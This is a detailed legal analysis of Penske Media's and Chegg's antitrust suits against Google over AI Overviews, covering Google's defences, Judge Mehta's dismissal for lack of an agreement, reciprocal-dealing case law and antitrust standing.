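Chegg published those results on 3 November 2026, about a month after Mehta dismissed its suit. Rosensweig said AI had "hit our business hard". EconoTimes' account of the results includes no comment from the company on the ruling. Chegg had no convertible debt left by then, but its cash and investments had fallen from $528 million at the end of 2024 to $43.6 million, mostly because it had repaid debt. The cost of more litigation would therefore probably matter more to Chegg than to Penske.

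### Did students leave because of Google or ChatGPT?

Chegg's troubles began before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. A year earlier, Rosensweig had told investors that students' interest in ChatGPT was slowing Chegg's growth in new customers, and the share price fell by almost half in a day. He later called himself a "poster child" for the shock of AI (Lutz, 2025, *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock*). Chegg's revenue fell by about 7% in 2023, when Google was still only testing AI answers in search.

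ChatGPT is also a close substitute for what Chegg sells. A student can paste in a problem, get a worked solution and ask about any unclear step, often for free. A student who goes straight to ChatGPT never sees a Google results page, so an order against AI Overviews would not bring that student back to Chegg.

Schultz nevertheless blamed Google for the crisis. "We would not need to review strategic alternatives if Google hadn't launched AI Overviews", he said when Chegg sued. The traffic figures partly support him. In the second quarter of 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, non-subscriber traffic was down only 8%. According to Chegg, Google began showing AI Overviews much more widely that August, including on educational questions. By January the decline was 49%.

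This is decent evidence that AI Overviews made things worse for Chegg, but it does not isolate their effect. ChatGPT was improving and gaining users in the same months, and a new academic year had begun. Students who had tried ChatGPT in the spring may have stopped paying for Chegg in the autumn.

Chegg's position in the ordinary search results may also have slipped. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, cited estimates from the analytics company SEMrush that Chegg's visits from unpaid search results had fallen by 34%, from 5.6 million to 3.7 million, and that the number of search terms for which it appeared had fallen by 68%. Tunguz took this as a sign that Google's AI was intercepting students. The drop in search terms suggests that Google was also ranking Chegg's pages lower or leaving them out, because an AI Overview does not remove Chegg's link from the results underneath. SEMrush's estimates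 are rough, but Chegg acknowledged in its 2025 annual report that its rankings had declined.

Chegg's explanations to investors varied. When it announced the lawsuit, it said Google had "unjustly retained traffic" that used to come to Chegg. When it cut 388 jobs that October, it blamed the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google. In its annual report's discussion of the business, it named AI Overviews first, then students' growing use of ChatGPT and similar products. Elsewhere in the report, it attributed the year's job cuts to increased competition and "student adoption of generative AI products", without mentioning Google.

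The annual report mentioned other problems. Chegg had been adding AI to its service since 2023, with help from OpenAI, but the new version had attracted fewer students than the company had hoped. American colleges had about 2.8 million fewer undergraduates than in 2010. That long decline can't explain a sudden fall in 2025, but it left Chegg with fewer potential customers.

Chegg sold some of its content to companies that might use it to train competing AI models. Content licensing brought in $10.8 million in 2025. These sales support Chegg's argument that the content has a price and that Google should have paid for it. The sales may also have helped improve some of the products now taking Chegg's customers.

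None of these statements quantifies how much of the damage came from Google and how much from other AI tools. Both probably did serious harm. ChatGPT was hurting Chegg first, and the sharp drop in traffic after August 2024 is hard to explain without AI Overviews. A more exact division would need data on searches and clicks, which Google has. If students had switched to ChatGPT, Google would have received fewer searches for homework questions, whereas if AI Overviews were satisfying them, the searches would have continued but the clicks would have fallen.

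An antitrust plaintiff must show that the illegal conduct was a material cause of its loss, but cannot collect damages for losses that came from something else. Chegg therefore would not have needed to prove that Google caused its whole decline, but at trial Google's lawyers could have read the jury years of Chegg's own remarks about ChatGPT. The claim for unpaid use of its content depended less on why subscribers left, since Google could owe Chegg for training a model on its solutions even if every lost subscriber had gone to ChatGPT.

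## Google's defence

Google argued in both suits that it had built a better search page, and that antitrust law exists to encourage companies to do that. It made the argument against Chegg from May 2025, and against Penske in motions filed on 6 November 2025 and 12 January 2026. Google told the court that Penske's claims were "legally defective in every way", according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search* (2025). The same lawyers represented Penske and Chegg, and Google said Penske had repeated Chegg's allegations "nearly verbatim". It asked Mehta to dismiss Penske's case with prejudice, which would prevent Penske from refiling the same claims in a revised complaint.

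Most of this defence would hold even if AI Overviews had taken many readers from publishers. Google argued that fewer clicks for Penske meant harm to a competitor, not to competition. Google also publicly disputes that it has harmed publishers. When Chegg sued, a spokesperson said AI Overviews improved search and gave people more opportunities to discover content, according to dig.watch's *Google faces lawsuit over AI search impact on publishers*.

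### A better results page

Google argued that Penske wanted people to keep having to open websites to find answers. "In PMC's preferred world, Google Search must be frozen in time", it wrote, with users visiting websites "speculatively" in the hope that the answer was there. PYMNTS's *Google Asks Judge to Reject Media Company Claims Over AI Search Overviews* (2026) quotes the passage from the January motion. People usually search to learn something, and visit websites only as a means to that. Someone who wants to know when a band's tour reaches Chicago, for example, may have to open two or three articles to find the date.

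Google described AI Overviews as another way of presenting search results, like featured snippets or knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that appear beside some results. According to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren’t Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit* (2026), Google said courts had already accepted those features as lawful improvements.

The law is fairly favorable to this argument. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court whose decisions bind Mehta wrote that judges should be "very skeptical" of claims that a dominant company harmed competition by redesigning its product. Judges lack expertise in product design, and a company that risks triple damages for each change may decide not to improve its product. But the court held some of Microsoft's design choices illegal, such as leaving its web browser out of the Windows tool for removing programs.

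Penske relied on that part of the Microsoft decision. It also cited *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco*, a 2010 appeal in which the court said that design changes "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". The case was a slightly awkward choice because the defendant, Tyco, won. Tyco had redesigned its hospital monitors so that competitors' cheaper sensors no longer worked with them. The court found that the new design was an improvement, and held that judges should not weigh an improvement's benefits against the harm to competitors.

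Penske's better reply was that it did not object to the design. Google could build whatever AI products it liked, Penske wrote, but not from articles it had used its monopoly to get for free. This is a good answer on the missing licence fees but a weaker one on the lost readers. Someone who finds the tour date in an AI Overview has no need to visit *Billboard*, whether or not Google paid for the article, so to that extent Penske was objecting to the design.

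Google also used the improvement argument against Penske's request to treat reciprocal dealing as automatically illegal. It said the benefits of AI Overviews were "facially apparent", and that courts should not condemn a new practice in a technology market without examining its effects. The Microsoft decision also supports Google on this point, because the appeals court declined for similar reasons to treat the bundling of a browser with Windows as automatically illegal. Penske answered that a judge normally needs evidence before choosing which test to apply, and that the cases Google cited had all reached the evidence stage. Even if Google was right, Mehta would still have had to weigh the harms and benefits, and could not have ended the case on this point alone.

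### Google's right to set its terms

Google next argued that it had no duty to index publishers' pages on the publishers' terms. It said it offered to include sites in search with all its current features, and that any publisher that disliked the offer could block Googlebot. On this view, Penske was asking a court to impose better terms. Google called its conduct a lawful refusal to deal and relied mainly on *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision.

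The case arose from a 1996 law that required local telephone companies to let new competitors use their networks. Verizon, the established company in New York, had to process orders from competitors such as AT&T when they signed up customers. Curtis Trinko's law firm, an AT&T customer, alleged that Verizon deliberately handled those orders badly so that customers would give up on its competitors. The Supreme Court held that this would not violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act even if true. Verizon might have broken the telephone rules, but antitrust law did not require it to help its competitors.

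The Court reasoned that a company has less incentive to build something valuable if it must then share it, and that its competitors have less incentive to build their own. Judges would also have to set the price and terms of sharing and supervise them for years. This second concern applies quite well to Google. If Mehta had ordered it to keep indexing *Variety* without using the articles for AI, he would have had to decide whether the order covered the AI models that help rank ordinary results, and perhaps where AI Overviews based on other sites could appear on the page. Another part of the reasoning applies less well, because the Court was reassured that regulators were already watching Verizon, whereas no American regulator supervises how Google treats websites.

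The Supreme Court extended the principle in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), where internet providers complained that a telephone company charged them too much for access to its lines. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to deal with its competitors also has no duty to offer them terms they find attractive.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) limits the right to refuse. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. Then the larger company demanded that Highlands take a smaller share of the revenue, and ended the ticket when Highlands refused. The larger company would not sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands, largely because the larger company had abandoned a profitable arrangement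 and turned away paying customers with no apparent purpose except to weaken a competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer boundary of what Section 2 forbids.

### Penske's answer to Trinko

Penske said that *Trinko* was irrelevant because its claims were based on "conditions placed by Google on the parties' dealings, not on a refusal to deal". It supplied Google with content and wanted Google to stop using one purchase to force another, not to share its search index or any other facility.

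The distinction matters because almost any tying arrangement can be described as a refusal to deal. International Salt, for example, refused to lease its machines to canneries that would not buy its salt. If *Trinko* protected every such refusal, little of the law against tying would remain, and nothing in the decision suggests that the Court meant to abolish that law.

Two recent decisions supported Penske. In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), a dominant maker of pipe insulation had allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors who bought from a new competitor. An appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to analyse this as a refusal to deal. In the second decision, in April 2025, Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising business. Google had made what Penske called a "near-identical"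 argument in that case. Brinkema answered that even if some of Google's conduct could be described as a conditional refusal to deal, a court need not judge it as a simple refusal to deal with rivals.

Google said that it neither bought content from publishers nor sold them traffic, and that it had never promised them any visits. If there was no trade, Google was just running its own search engine as it saw fit, which is much closer to what *Trinko* protects. Penske seems to have had the better argument on this point, but only if Google and the publishers were really trading with each other, because Google would then have attached a condition to the trade and the law of reciprocal dealing would apply.

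Penske also argued that even if *Trinko* applied, so did the exception in *Aspen Skiing*, because Google had spent years inviting publishers to supply pages for search before it changed the terms in its own favour. Google replied that Penske had not alleged that any earlier course of dealing had ended.

Penske's fallback argument, the *Aspen Skiing* exception, is weaker. The ski company in that case stopped selling the joint ticket altogether and gave up sales. Google still indexes *Variety* and sends it visitors, and there is no sign that it gave up anything by adding AI Overviews. The exception also protects rivals, and Penske had just told Mehta that *Trinko* did not apply because Penske was a supplier to Google's search engine, "not a horizontal rival". Elsewhere in the same brief, it said Google competed with it in online publishing. A company can be both, but Penske needed to be mainly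 a supplier to escape *Trinko* and mainly a competitor to use *Aspen Skiing*.

### Who puts the pressure on publishers?

Google denied that it was coercing anyone. In May 2025 it said that publishers chose to make their content available for its index, according to MLex (2025). It later added that they did so for "the visibility and discoverability benefits". Google argued that any pressure Penske felt to stay in the index came from "other publishers competing for search engine users' attention".

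This is partly true. If *Billboard* blocked Googlebot, it would lose people searching for music news to a magazine that hadn't. Penske itself described much the same pressure in its argument about a race to the bottom.

But publishers would compete with one another even if there were several strong search engines. Leaving Google is so damaging because the search market offers no real alternative to it. Penske made a similar reply, and pointed out that Google's own staff had written of a "forced choice". It also said that Google was disputing the facts, which a defendant cannot do in a motion to dismiss. Google's argument here looks like its weakest, at least at that stage of the case.

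### Cheap content and other buyers

Penske said free content gave Google an unfair advantage over companies building competing AI search engines. Google answered that antitrust law encourages companies to lower their costs. It cited a 2018 appeals court decision in a suit by Philadelphia taxi companies against Uber, which had entered the city without the expensive permits that taxi owners had to buy. The court threw out the antitrust claim because Uber's lower costs did not in themselves harm competition.

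Penske replied that the court had approved of lower costs because they led to more competition, better products and lower prices. Giving Google free content did the opposite, Penske said, because it protected a monopoly and left publishers with less to spend on journalism. Google called the warnings about declining quality "sky-is-falling hyperbole" and said the quality of its search engine depends on its ability to answer people's questions. Penske argued that this supported its own case, because the answers depend on someone continuing to write the articles.

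Google also said it had not stopped any competing search engine from getting the same content free. Penske had written that "some" competitors had to pay much more, and Google took this to mean that others paid nothing, which Penske called an unreasonable reading. The dispute points to a real gap in the complaint. To prove that free content protected Google's monopoly, Penske would eventually have needed to show that paying for content held back companies that could otherwise have challenged Google in search. A list of licensing deals shows that some companies pay, but not that the payments are large enough to matter to a company the size of Microsoft or OpenAI.

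Google's last argument was that publishers could still sell their content to others. Articles are what economists call non-rivalrous goods, so Penske can license the same *Rolling Stone* article to any number of AI companies, and Google had not demanded exclusive rights. Penske's own complaint described a busy market for AI licences, and Google asked how it could have shut competitors out of it.

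Penske answered that Google had underpaid it, and that it did not also have to show that Google had shut out other buyers. It cited *Knevelbaard Dairies v. Kraft Foods* (2000), in which an appeals court held that dairy farmers could sue over milk prices that cheese makers had allegedly pushed down. The case supports Penske on what kind of injury counts. But the farmers accused the cheese makers of conspiring with one another, which is illegal in itself, while Google was a single company getting a good price.

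Google's point about other buyers is a strong reply to the claim that it closed off the market for AI content, but a weaker one to the underpayment claim, since the other licences suggest that the right price was more than zero.

Google separately argued that the state-law claim for unjust enrichment required fraud, coercion or a mistaken transfer, and that Penske had alleged none of these. Penske did allege coercion throughout its complaint, so this defence depended largely on Google winning the argument over whether it had coerced Penske.

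### Which arguments Mehta accepted

Mehta clearly adopted Google's argument that the publishers had not alleged an agreement. The day after the November motion, Whitford (2025) reported in *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* that Google had made this argument against both companies. Mehta wrote that sending visitors to websites in the expected way "is simply how a general search engine works", according to Bryant (2026) in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*. He also agreed with Google that Penske had not plausibly described AI Overviews and Search as separate products, as Singh (2026) explains in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*.

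This second holding is close to the product-improvement argument, but narrower. Tying requires two products, and Mehta saw only one, so he did not have to decide whether a monopolist may make any change to its search page that users like.

Accounts of the ruling do not show the judge relying on *Trinko*. He had little need for it on the reciprocal dealing claims, because without an agreement there was no condition for Google to defend. For the same reason, he did not need to decide whether the pressure on publishers came from Google or from one another. But the monopoly maintenance claim did not require an agreement, and Google had also argued that publishers were the wrong companies to bring it.

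Google does not appear to have published a response to the ruling. If the publishers appeal and persuade the higher court that there was an agreement after all, Google can still raise *Trinko* and its other arguments as alternative reasons to uphold the dismissal.

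## Whether publishers and Google had an agreement

Penske and Chegg both said that Google sent them visitors and took their content for AI in return. Mehta largely accepted that Google took the content. *Google AI Overview Lawsuit Dismissed* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him describing creators "whose content Google takes and repurposes without compensation". But Mehta found nothing in either complaint to show that Google had agreed to give the companies anything for their content, and without an agreement there was no reciprocal dealing.

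### Where the law of reciprocal dealing comes from

The leading case is *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order that Consolidated, a food wholesaler and retailer, sell Gentry, a maker of dried onion and garlic it had bought. Many of Consolidated's suppliers were soup makers, who used a lot of onion and garlic. They had an obvious reason to start buying from Gentry, and Consolidated encouraged them to. A soup maker ought to choose its onion powder on price and quality, and the Court called the wish to keep a big customer happy "an irrelevant and alien factor".

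But this was a merger case, so the Commission had to show that the purchase might reduce future competition, not that any particular soup maker had agreed to anything. The decision explains why reciprocity can do harm but gives little guidance on what counts as a reciprocal agreement, so the lower courts had to work that out.

In *Betaseed v. U and I* (1982), a seed company sued a sugar company that bought beets from farmers and also sold beet seed. Betaseed said the sugar company would buy beets only from farmers who planted the sugar company's own seed. The trial judge ruled for the sugar company without a trial, and the appeals court in San Francisco reversed. It treated coercive reciprocal dealing as closely related to tying, except that the pressure came from a buyer, which had allegedly used its power over its suppliers to make them take seed. The farmers grew their beets under contract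 with the company, so an agreement was easy to show. The dispute was over whether the company had forced the seed on them.

*Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital* (1990) is closer to the publishers' situation. A Florida hospital had gone into business with a supplier of home medical equipment. Home-care nurses strongly influenced which supplier a patient chose, and they depended on the hospital for patients. A competing supplier said the hospital had used this dependence to get the nurses to recommend its partner. The appeals court in Atlanta restored a jury's verdict against the hospital. Under the court's definition, coercive dealing is unlawful when one party has enough market power to "unduly influence" another into treating it better than a free market would, and the other party then acts in line with the arrangement.

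Penske Media Corporation led its argument with this definition. The hospital had offered a stream of referrals rather than a priced product, and the definition concerns power and compliance more than promises. But the full appeals court later agreed to rehear the case and vacated the decision, so other judges do not have to follow it. The definition also assumes there is an "arrangement" for the weaker party to comply with.

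Penske also cited *Intergraph v. Intel* (1999). Intergraph, which made workstations that ran on Intel's chips, said Intel had withheld technical information and supplies to make it give up patent rights. That resembles withholding search traffic to get articles, but the case is a slightly odd choice because the appeals court set aside a trial judge's order that Intel keep supplying Intergraph.

Google relied on decisions in which the evidence showed only that one company had acted on its own. In *Great Escape v. Union City Body* (1986), the appeals court in Chicago found that a company had bought from another to "maintain good relations". In a 1974 case against Airco, a producer of industrial gases, the judge found that the purchases were meant to "curry favor". Suppose a printing firm buys its delivery vans from its biggest customer without anyone asking it to. Other van dealers lose business,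 just as Gentry's competitors did, but the printer decided by itself, so there is no agreement for a court to condemn.

None of the appeals courts in these cases sits above Mehta. He was free to take whichever reasoning persuaded him.

### Why one company's policy is not enough

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a reciprocal dealing claim under that section fails without one. In a 1919 case against the soap maker Colgate, the Supreme Court held that a company acting alone may announce its terms in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who ignores them. Colgate had told shops what prices to charge and stopped supplying those that charged less. A shop that kept its prices up had not necessarily made an agreement with Colgate.

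Most businesses adapt to the policies of the companies they depend on. If adapting were enough to make an agreement, Section 1 would cover much of what companies do on their own, which Congress left to Section 2.

Penske also pleaded reciprocal dealing under Section 2, and Google does have monopoly power. Mehta rejected that claim too, because he treated reciprocal dealing as a trade by definition. Singh, a critic of Google's conduct who accepts much of Mehta's doctrinal analysis, describes the rule as requiring two parties to agree to buy from one another. That requirement seems harder to justify under Section 2 than under Section 1. A monopolist can violate Section 2 by imposing a condition unilaterally, and it isn't obvious why the condition should become harmless because the other side didn't agree to it.

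According to Singh, tying is different because it depends on whether a company makes access to one product conditional on accepting another, not on whether the two sides agreed to exchange products. In practice, a tie usually includes a sale, which serves as the agreement. The canneries that used International Salt's machines had signed leases, but websites in Google's index have signed no similar contract.

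### Google's argument that it promised nothing

In its March 2026 reply brief, Google scornfully described the supposed deal as "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" that Penske was accusing it of breaching, according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026). Breaching a bargain is normally a matter for contract law, whereas Penske needed a bargain that itself restrained trade.

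Google denied that it had sold or promised any visits. It said that appearing in search was a free service and that any traffic resulted from users' choices, because it could not make anyone click on a link. Google also tells site owners in its public guidance that it does not guarantee to crawl, index or show any page, even one that follows all its rules, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of visitors.

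Penske Media Corporation answered that Google's side of the deal was distribution, which meant showing links in a way that "in fact induces user clicks" but not forcing anyone to click. Penske also argued that the service was not free, because publishers gave Google content in exchange. Penske cited an appeals court's 2023 decision in *Epic Games v. Apple* that an antitrust market can include a product that nobody sells for money, and a 1995 case in which a federal court in California accepted a market for referrals from doctors. Google cited two medical cases in which the courts had found no evidence that anyone bought or sold referrals. Penske pointed out that the judges in both cases had ruled after seeing the evidence.

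Penske probably had the better argument about clicks. A hospital can't make a patient accept the nurse it suggests, and a doctor can't make a patient see a particular specialist, but referrals are still valuable and people bargain over them. However, most of the cases Penske cited on this point are about whether referral traffic can be a market. Referral traffic can be valuable, and even have a market, without Google having agreed to supply it to Penske.

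### How Mehta reached his answer

Mehta reasoned that, if the publishers were right, Google sold traffic and bought content, and had made one trade depend on the other. As Schwartz summarises the ruling, the publishers had not alleged negotiated terms, commitments, or communications showing that the two sides agreed. Mehta accepted Google's argument that they had not identified a promise of "any specific amount of traffic—or any traffic whatsoever".

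Mehta thought the apparent exchange of access for traffic could be explained without an agreement. Publishers let Googlebot in because search traffic is good for their business, he reasoned, and would do so whether or not Google had promised them anything. Google copies pages automatically and links to them because that is what its product does. The publishers had pleaded an "expectation" of traffic in return for free content. "But an expectation is not an agreement", he wrote in the passage that Bryant quotes. "It is simply how a general search engine works."

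The reasoning resembles *Twombly*, where the telephone companies' separate interests explained their conduct just as well as a conspiracy would have.

Mehta was also concerned about the implications of the publishers' theory. Google treats *Variety* much as it treats any other website, so if allowing Googlebot to crawl a site and hoping for visitors creates an agreement, Google has one with every website it indexes, including many whose owners have never thought about Google.

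In a second version of the claim, Penske and Chegg described the exchange as a tie, in which publishers had to supply content for AI to get the search traffic they wanted. Singh reports that Mehta rejected this on the same reasoning, because Google does not promise publishers any particular amount of traffic or make such an amount conditional on their content. Mehta had made a similar point about who was buying and who was selling in his March ruling against the publisher of the *Helena World Chronicle*.

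Self-interest cannot by itself show that there was no bargain, because people who make bargains nearly always act in their own interest. *Twombly* concerned competing telephone companies, and because competitors are supposed to act separately, a separate motive is a good reason to doubt that they conspired. For a supplier and a customer, a more useful test is whether each would stop if the other did. Penske would presumably block Googlebot if Google stopped sending visitors, and Google gives a blocked page at most a bare link. Each one's conduct depends on the other's, which might not have been true of the telephone companies.

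The worry that every website would have an agreement with Google is also weaker than it first appears. Large internet companies have contracts with enormous numbers of people, and most agreements are legal. An agreement is only the first thing a plaintiff must prove under Section 1. But Penske Media Corporation had asked Mehta to apply the strict rule for tying, which requires a plaintiff to show little more than market power and a "not insubstantial" amount of affected commerce. The Supreme Court once treated about $200,000 as enough. If Mehta had accepted both the broad definition of an agreement and the strict rule, many websites might have had a claim against Google for changing its results page.

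### Three websites

Three hypothetical websites help show when a publisher has an agreement with Google and when it doesn't. One reviews bicycles, one publishes recipes and one is about garden birds. All three get most of their visitors from Google.

The bicycle site signs a licence in which Google promises to feature the site's reviews in a shopping panel for a year, and the site lets Google use them in AI answers without payment. They have an agreement because each has promised something in return for the other's promise. The agreement may well be legal, since the site may have been happy to sign it, but a court could still ask whether Google had used its power to get those terms.

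A publisher can have an agreement with Google without signing anything. Suppose the owner of a recipe site has put a nosnippet instruction on her pages, which keeps them out of AI Overviews. A manager at Google emails her to say that Google will remove the site from search on 1 June unless she lets it use the recipes in AI answers. She replies that she will take the instruction off, and does. This is an agreement because Google made a demand, she accepted it, and each side knew what it was getting. Her reluctance does not help Google, because it is what would make the agreement coercive. In *Perma Life Mufflers* (1968), where dealers had signed franchise contracts they disliked, the Supreme Court said a dealer could allege a combination with the supplier from the day he "unwillingly complied".

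If she had removed the instruction without replying, the case would be closer. Her lawyers would say the timing showed consent, while Google's would cite *Colgate* and say she had merely adapted to Google's terms. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a case about a weedkiller distributor, the Supreme Court said that going along with a supplier's suggested prices was not enough to prove an agreement. The evidence also had to show that the supplier had sought the distributor's agreement and that the distributor had communicated it.

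The owner of the bird site has never heard from Google. He put his pages online years ago and did nothing to keep Googlebot out. He has noticed his own sentences, slightly reworded, in AI Overviews. He resents this, but he needs the visitors he gets from Google. On Mehta's reasoning he has no agreement with Google, because Google never asked him for anything and would have treated his pages the same way if he had never noticed his sentences in the Overviews.

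Penske was in roughly the same position as the bird site, although it is a much larger business and has lawyers. It knew what Google was doing, objected and stayed in the index. It did not allege anything like the email to the recipe site.

This line is uncomfortable because the last two owners are under the same pressure. A search engine with 5% of the market would probably have to send the email or offer money, because websites that disliked its terms would lose little by blocking its crawler. Google can start using the pages and see who leaves. So the more power a company has, the less it needs to ask, and without asking it may never make the agreement that Section 1 requires. The usual answer is that Section 2 deals with companies powerful enough to act alone, which is fair as legal design but helps publishers only if they are allowed to sue under Section 2.

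### Can conduct amount to an agreement?

Penske replied that the two sides' conduct showed they had an agreement. It alleged a longstanding exchange of content for traffic and called this a "bilateral understanding", a phrase from a case Google had cited, a 1975 decision about the gas dealer Empire Gas.

Penske was right that the law does not require a formal agreement. Companies that fix prices rarely write it down, and the Supreme Court said in 1946, in a case against the big tobacco companies, that "no formal agreement is necessary". Tobitt (2026), in *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google*, reports that Mehta found no "formal bargain" between Google and publishers. If he meant that the publishers needed something like a signed contract, he asked for more than the law requires, and an appeals court could reverse him for it. But his other remarks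 suggest that he found no bargain at all, formal or informal. The Ars Technica report on Slashdot says he noted that Google's "implicit agreement" with websites was not legally relevant. That wording is imprecise, since an implicit agreement would have been relevant. Mehta's view was that an expectation did not amount to an agreement, even an implicit one.

Penske's evidence of an understanding included Google's references to a "fundamental fair exchange", its claim that publishers who contribute good content "are rewarded with search traffic", and a Microsoft executive's February 2026 blog post about the "implicit value exchange" on which the open web was built. These statements show that the industry, Google included, has long seen search as good for both sides, but not that Google took on an obligation. Similarly, a restaurant guide might say that restaurants feed its inspectors and it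 sends them diners, but that statement wouldn't give a restaurant left out of the next edition an agreement to enforce.

Suppose, however, that the guide is used by nine-tenths of all diners. It now prints the recipes of every restaurant it lists, so that readers can cook the dishes at home, and a restaurant can keep its recipes out only by leaving the guide. The guide still hasn't promised anyone diners, but it has attached a condition to being listed, and the restaurants know it. This is much closer to Penske's account, in which Google required publishers to accept every use of their content "as a condition to providing any search traffic".

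Mehta's reasoning seems weakest here, because a company can set a condition without making a promise. A nightclub can require a dress code without promising guests a good evening. Google did not guarantee any number of visits, so it made no promise about traffic, but it could still have set a condition. Singh's own description of tying depends on conditions. Google could reply that a condition is only a policy until somebody agrees to it, which leads back to *Colgate*.

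An older case involving Google complicates that reply. In a 2006 case, the writer Blake Field sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. The federal court in Nevada held that he had in effect given Google a licence, because he knew that a short instruction in the pages' code would have stopped the copies from being shown and had not used it. So Google has benefited before from the idea that a website owner can consent by leaving a site open. Both results can be right, because a licence needs only one person's permission, which can be given for nothing, while reciprocal dealing also requires Google to have given something in return. Still, if leaving a site open counts as consent, the publishers have at least part of what they need to show an agreement.

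Penske also had to show that publishers agreed to the new terms, however unwillingly, but its own brief made this harder. In it, Penske accused Google of misappropriating publishers' content and putting it to "unauthorized uses", which implies that the publishers had not agreed to those uses. The brief also opens with the charge that Google "shattered the longstanding bargain" behind the open internet, so that bargain is not the one now restraining trade. Penske could consistently argue that Google broke an old deal and forced a new one on publishers, but most of the evidence of mutual benefit, such as the "fair exchange" post, concerns the old deal.

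### Whether Mehta decided too early

Penske also said that whether an agreement existed was a question of fact, which Mehta should have left for later. Judges had decided *Great Escape* and the Airco case after seeing the evidence, but Mehta had only the complaints, which alleged a longstanding agreement.

Under *Twombly*, the judge did not have to accept the complaint's use of the word "agreement". The dispute was over whether the facts in the complaint, taken as true, could plausibly amount to one. Both sides largely agreed that Google crawled the sites, sent some traffic, added AI Overviews and offered no separate way to opt out of them. They disagreed about the legal meaning of these events, which is the kind of question judges often settle early.

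There is also reason to doubt that more evidence would have rescued the claim, because Penske and Chegg said they were parties to the agreement themselves. Any demand Google had sent them, or acceptance they had sent Google, would be in their own files. The customers in *Twombly*, by contrast, were outsiders who could not know what the telephone companies had said to one another in private.

Google's internal records could have helped answer the narrower question of whether it regarded publishers' silence as consent. A plan to treat every site still open on a certain date as having accepted AI uses would have made the bird site look more like the recipe site. The documents already made public in the government's case did not show such a plan. Mehta was probably entitled to decide, without hearing more, that Google had not promised traffic, but he had less reason to be sure that it had not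 imposed a condition that publishers then accepted.

### What lawyers and publishers have said

Lawyers had published little detailed comment on this part of the ruling by early December 2026. In Singh's view, Mehta rejected the theories that these plaintiffs chose, and courts expect a plaintiff to name a precise theory even when the market is new and changing fast. She does not argue that he misread the law of reciprocal dealing. She would start from Google's power as a buyer of content. Google acquires the same pages for indexing and for AI, which she treats as separate purposes. Such a claim would not depend on Google having promised anyone visitors.

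The lack of an agreement was a problem for only some of the publishers' claims, so some news coverage overstated the ruling. The Slashdot report concluded that antitrust law did not apply because Google had no formal arrangement with either company, and Bryant wrote that Mehta had found antitrust laws did not apply to AI Overviews of news stories.

Schwartz quotes Jason Kint of Digital Content Next asking people to strip away the "legal technicalities and antitrust mumbo jumbo". Kint said this left a company with an illegal search monopoly that was taking journalism for its AI products and sending back less and less traffic. Publishers had raised this harm in the government's case, where it went unaddressed, and had now failed with their own. His frustration is understandable, but he is criticizing the results of the law more than Mehta's reading of it.

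Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation* reports that Lim called the March dismissal of *Helena* a setback for Penske but not a decisive defeat, because it rested on deficiencies in how the plaintiffs had pleaded their case. That view now looks a little optimistic. Penske had filed its own amended complaint in December 2025, three months before the ruling, so it had drafted its account of the agreement without knowing how Mehta would treat a similar one.

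If Penske or Chegg appeals, the appeals court will decide whether the complaints describe an agreement without deferring to Mehta's view. The publishers' best chance is probably to rely less on the traffic they expected and more on the condition Google set. They would still have to explain how staying in the index amounted to accepting that condition.

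## Whether publishers can sue over Google's search monopoly

A publisher does not have to prove an agreement to sue a monopolist under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, and Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. But not every business hurt by that monopoly can collect damages. In March 2026 Mehta held that two newspaper companies had no right to sue over it, and in September he dismissed Penske's and Chegg's monopoly maintenance claims as well.

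These decisions are consistent because Mehta condemned Google's payments for exclusive default placement in 2024, while the publishers objected mainly to a more direct harm, Google's use of their articles in AI answers, which no court had found illegal. To rely on the 2024 ruling, they had to argue that Google would have treated them better if it had stronger competitors. That is quite plausible, but antitrust law often bars businesses from suing over such indirect losses.

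### Who may sue under antitrust law

The Clayton Act of 1914 lets "any person" whose business or property is injured by an antitrust violation sue for triple damages. Read literally, this would include suppliers, landlords, employees and even the shops where those employees spend their wages. The Supreme Court has narrowed it by requiring private plaintiffs to have antitrust standing. The Justice Department does not need antitrust standing to sue, because it enforces the law for the public.

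The main limit comes from *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick, a large maker of bowling equipment, had taken over bowling centres that could not pay their debts to it. Competing centres sued, saying the purchases broke merger law because Brunswick was so much bigger than them. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million before trebling, for the profits they would have made if the failing centres had closed. The Supreme Court threw out the award because the competing centres had lost money from more competition. It held that a plaintiff must show injury "of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent" that comes from whatever makes the conduct illegal.

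Suppose a ferry company keeps its monopoly on trips to an island by paying every harbour to turn other ferries away. Passengers pay higher fares, and a competing ferry company with nowhere to dock loses sales. Both could sue because they were harmed in the ferry market, where the payments reduced competition. A bakery that would have sold sandwiches to the competing ferry company also loses money because of the payments, but it probably could not sue because it is neither a ferry company nor a passenger.

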